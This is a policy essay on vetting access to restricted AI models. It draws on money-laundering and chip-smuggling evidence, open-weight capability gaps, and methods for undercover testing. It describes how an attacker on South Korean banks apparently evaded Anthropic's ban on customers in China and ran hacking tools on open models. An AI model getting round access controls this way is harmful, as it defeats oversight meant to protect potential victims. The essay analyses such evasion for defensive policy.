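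Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that authorities in Europe provisionally froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. In 2023 it still put confiscation below 2 percent.

The seizure rate reflects the work of police and courts as much as that of banks, so it is misleading to quote these figures, as people sometimes do, as if banks missed 98 percent or more of dirty money. Money counts as missed when a bank correctly reports a drug trafficker but the police are too busy to follow up, and cash that police find in a car without any bank's help counts as a success. The total amount of dirty money, on which the rate is based, is also very uncertain because there are no full records of the world's drug trade.

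In 2020 the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol asked whether anti-money-laundering policy was the world's least effective policy experiment. He calculated that the policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with it cost more than 100 times what authorities recovered from criminals.

There are good objections to the calculation, since recovered money is only one of the benefits. Bank records also help convict people whose money is never found, and the rules may discourage some crimes altogether. The criminologists Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data were too poor to evaluate the system seriously, which is a problem for its critics and defenders alike. But these objections show only that the benefits could be larger than Pol's figure, and nobody has measured them in more than 30 years of rules. Pol's estimate is weak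 evidence that the rules achieve nothing, though the low recoveries are good evidence that the rules have not made laundering rare.

Laundering fees are another clue to how well the checks work, because launderers should charge more if dirty money is harder to move. American investigators have described Chinese networks that take only 1 or 2 percent, which suggests that the checks are no great obstacle for those networks' clients. An AI developer could likewise track what illicit resellers charge for access to its models. A price well above the developer's own would suggest that its checks are hard to get past, while a discount would suggest that accounts are easy to obtain.

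### Estimates of smuggled AI chips

Chip smuggling is easier to estimate than money laundering because one company, Nvidia, makes most of the relevant chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

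Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 282,000 in total. It reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

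| Estimate, through 2025 | Middle figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers' sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If investigators know about 100,000 smuggled chips, the real total could be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent or a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI allowed for any rate between these two, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

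Two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the known chips. If both had stayed hidden, the known total would have been around 30,000 units, and an analyst using the same method would probably have made a far lower estimate. The two ways of estimating the total roughly agree, which is encouraging, but some of the same chips appear in both, and both rely on reporting by the same journalists.

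Earlier work used even rougher evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, but CNAS (2025) described the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same chips. For the whole of 2024, CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

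Customs records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia on China's side but only $0.6 billion of server exports to China on Malaysia's, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips on that route alone. Chinese importers may have declared the servers honestly because selling the chips is legal in China, whereas exporters in Malaysia had a reason to hide them.

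These estimates show beyond reasonable doubt that diversion was large. They don't give an evasion rate, because that would also require counting failed attempts, and Epoch AI left known failures out of its database.

### What undercover tests can measure

An undercover tester poses as a customer who should be refused, so any approval is a known false acceptance. An auditor reading old files cannot be sure which approvals were false acceptances, because a clever impostor's file may look perfect.

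GAO has used fake companies to test controls on sensitive goods. In 2009 it reported that it had used one to buy sensitive military and dual-use parts inside the United States, and had then mailed dummy versions of some of them abroad without being stopped. In 2016 it reported that three fake companies had applied for licenses to buy radioactive material. Regulators turned two away. The third got a license and secured commitments from sellers, but GAO did not buy anything.

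Three applications can prove that a weakness exists, but measuring how common it is requires many more attempts, on randomly chosen targets. For example, American states send teenagers into randomly selected shops to try to buy cigarettes, and the share of shops that sold to them fell from about 40 percent in 1997 to under 10 percent by 2011. Neither export control nor banking has a comparable official figure. The closest substitute is Findley and colleagues' shell-company experiments.

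An AI developer could test its vetting fairly cheaply by hiring an outside team to submit applications that it should refuse under its rules, mixed in with real ones without the reviewers' knowledge. The team could change one detail at a time, such as whether the supposed client answers the phone, to learn which evidence affects the decision. Some of the test applicants should be genuine researchers with unusual backgrounds, because a developer that tested only impostors could get a perfect score by refusing everybody. The developer should make sure that an approved test account never receives the dangerous capability, and should get permission from the company that runs its identity checks.

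Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers approve impostors. If they approve 10 of 50, the best estimate of the false acceptance rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. If they approve 80 of 400, the range is 16 to 24 percent.

A single attempt also understates the danger when applicants can try again. If an impostor has a 20 percent chance each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in three tries is:

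1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, or about 49 percent

Testers should therefore reapply after a refusal, as a determined impostor would.

Tests will probably miss the most sophisticated kinds of fraud, because hired testers may be less skilled than a government's spies and can't lawfully use a forged passport. Tests also measure only how often impostors who apply are approved, not how many real impostors there are. But a developer that knew it approved one impostor in five would know much more about its checks than BIS or most banks know about theirs.

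### What a refused customer can buy or use instead

Under US export law, an item has *foreign availability* if a country can get a comparable one from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. BIS can respond by dropping the control or approving licenses. But the president can keep the control for national security reasons while the government tries to persuade other supplier countries to adopt it. When Congress rewrote the export control law in 2018, it added a warning that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective if the item is widely available elsewhere.

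The definition covers both quality and quantity. Refusing to sell a missile builder an American radar loses the American seller a sale and prevents nothing if the builder can buy an equally good one from a firm in another country next week, but the refusal still does some good if the other radar has half the range and a two-year waiting list.

Launderers who can't get a bank account can use cash, but it is heavy. A million dollars in $20 bills weighs about 50 kilograms, while a million euros in €500 notes weighs a little over two kilograms. The European Central Bank stopped issuing €500 notes in 2019 because of concerns about crime. Couriers may also steal the cash or be arrested with it.

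Cryptocurrency can cross borders in minutes. Chainalysis, a company that traces it, estimated that criminal addresses received at least $40.9 billion in 2024, and expected the figure to grow as it identified more of them. That is far less than the $1.6 trillion that the UN estimated was laundered in 2009. Many cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of every payment, and a launderer who wants to buy a house usually has to convert the money at a business that checks customers.

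Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget therefore gets fewer chips than it would if it could buy them legally, even if inspectors never catch the smugglers.

### How close open-weight models are

The main substitute for a restricted AI model is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without applying for access. Its value to a refused customer depends on how much less capable it is than the restricted models.

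In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. The simulations had no defenders, so success in them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company's network.

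Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step test on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. At that point, a refused customer who wanted this ability could not get it from K3.

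Moonshot's next model was much stronger. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
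| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved more than twice as many as K3. The cuts also lowered its score on this test to slightly below that of an open model people could already download. This is a sensible way to apply the idea of foreign availability, because a new model adds little danger if it is no better at hacking than one attackers already have.

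However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in longer attacks on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network. Removing the training material therefore did not stop Moonshot from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone can download. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June to a limited group of vetted partners, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so that level of ability was restricted for about five months.

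Results on general measures are similar. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that by December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days. Raschka compared them only with models that the public could use. A developer's unreleased models may be further ahead, and those are the models for which strict vetting would protect the most.

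### The attacks on South Korean banks

A real attacker can combine restricted and unrestricted tools. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign that had stolen data from South Korean financial firms over the previous few weeks (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*). Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

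The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that lets an AI model carry out security tests. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the open model in Moonshot's comparison. The attacker also used models from Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's AI company, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where stolen Korean data was for sale.

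CrowdStrike found a prompt that placed the user in Guangdong, China, and thought the details in it were probably the attacker's. If so, the attacker had evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in China and had a substitute that needed no approval. Closing the Claude account would have made it harder to find buyers for the data, but ARTEX would have kept working. A stricter program for security researchers might have made no difference, since a question about Telegram groups is not a request for hacking help.

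One case can't show how often attackers switch to open models, and nobody knows whether this attacker first tried and failed to get a more capable model. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also put much of the blame on the victims, saying their poor defenses had let the attacker in. A less capable model may be enough to attack poorly defended targets.

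### How much better vetting helps when there are substitutes

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a restricted model. Twenty of them evade the vetting. Of the 80 who are refused, half find a substitute that is just as good:

20 + (80 × 0.5) = 60

Now suppose the developer improves its vetting so much that only ten evade it. It refuses 90, and half of them find a substitute:

10 + (90 × 0.5) = 55

The developer has halved its evasion rate, but the number of people who obtain the capability has fallen only from 60 to 55. Forty of the original 60 were already using substitutes, and half of the ten newly refused people found one too. The same improvement would lower the total only from 92 to 91 if 90 percent of refused customers could find a substitute, but from 28 to 19 if 10 percent could. A developer therefore gains most from strict vetting when it is well ahead of the open models.

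The example treats the substitute as equal to the original, and it often isn't. In July, K3 got about 60 percent as far through the simulated network as the best American models. Steps in a simulation are not units of harm, but suppose a substitute is worth 60 percent as much to a misuser. The table counts each person who uses one as 0.6 of a person with the restricted model:

| Value of the substitute | Total when 20% evade vetting | Total when 10% evade vetting |
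|---|---|---|
| Same as the restricted model | 60 | 55 |
| 60% of the restricted model | 44 | 37 |
| Worthless for the task | 20 | 10 |

If the substitute is useless for the task, as K3 was for exploiting a Chrome flaw to run code, halving evasion halves the total help that barred customers get. The case for vetting is therefore strongest for abilities that open models lack.

Delay also has value, though how much depends on what defenders do with it. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, and an open model can find it in June. If the software maker repairs the flaw by April and hospitals install the repair, an attacker who had to wait for the open model can't exploit the flaw. If the repair takes until December, the attacker has six months to exploit it.

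The argument that vetting makes refused customers pay more elsewhere is weaker for AI than for chips or cash. AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, but a refused attacker who turns to an open model may save money and can afford many more attempts.

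A refused misuser may also move to a downloaded model, where the developer can no longer monitor them. Exporters and banks would recognize this disadvantage. Anthropic could warn the victims of the Chinese-linked campaign in 2025 because the attackers were using Claude. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen them. This is another reason to keep watching some doubtful customers under full safeguards instead of banning them.

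An AI developer could adopt its own version of the foreign availability test. Every few months, it could compare each restricted capability with what the best open models can do, and relax the checks where those models are nearly as capable. Otherwise it would keep turning away honest researchers to withhold something that attackers can download. After AISI's December results, Anthropic has a weaker case for strict checks on hacking help at the level of Mythos 5 than it had in June. But AISI tested only hacking, so its results are no reason to relax checks on biology.
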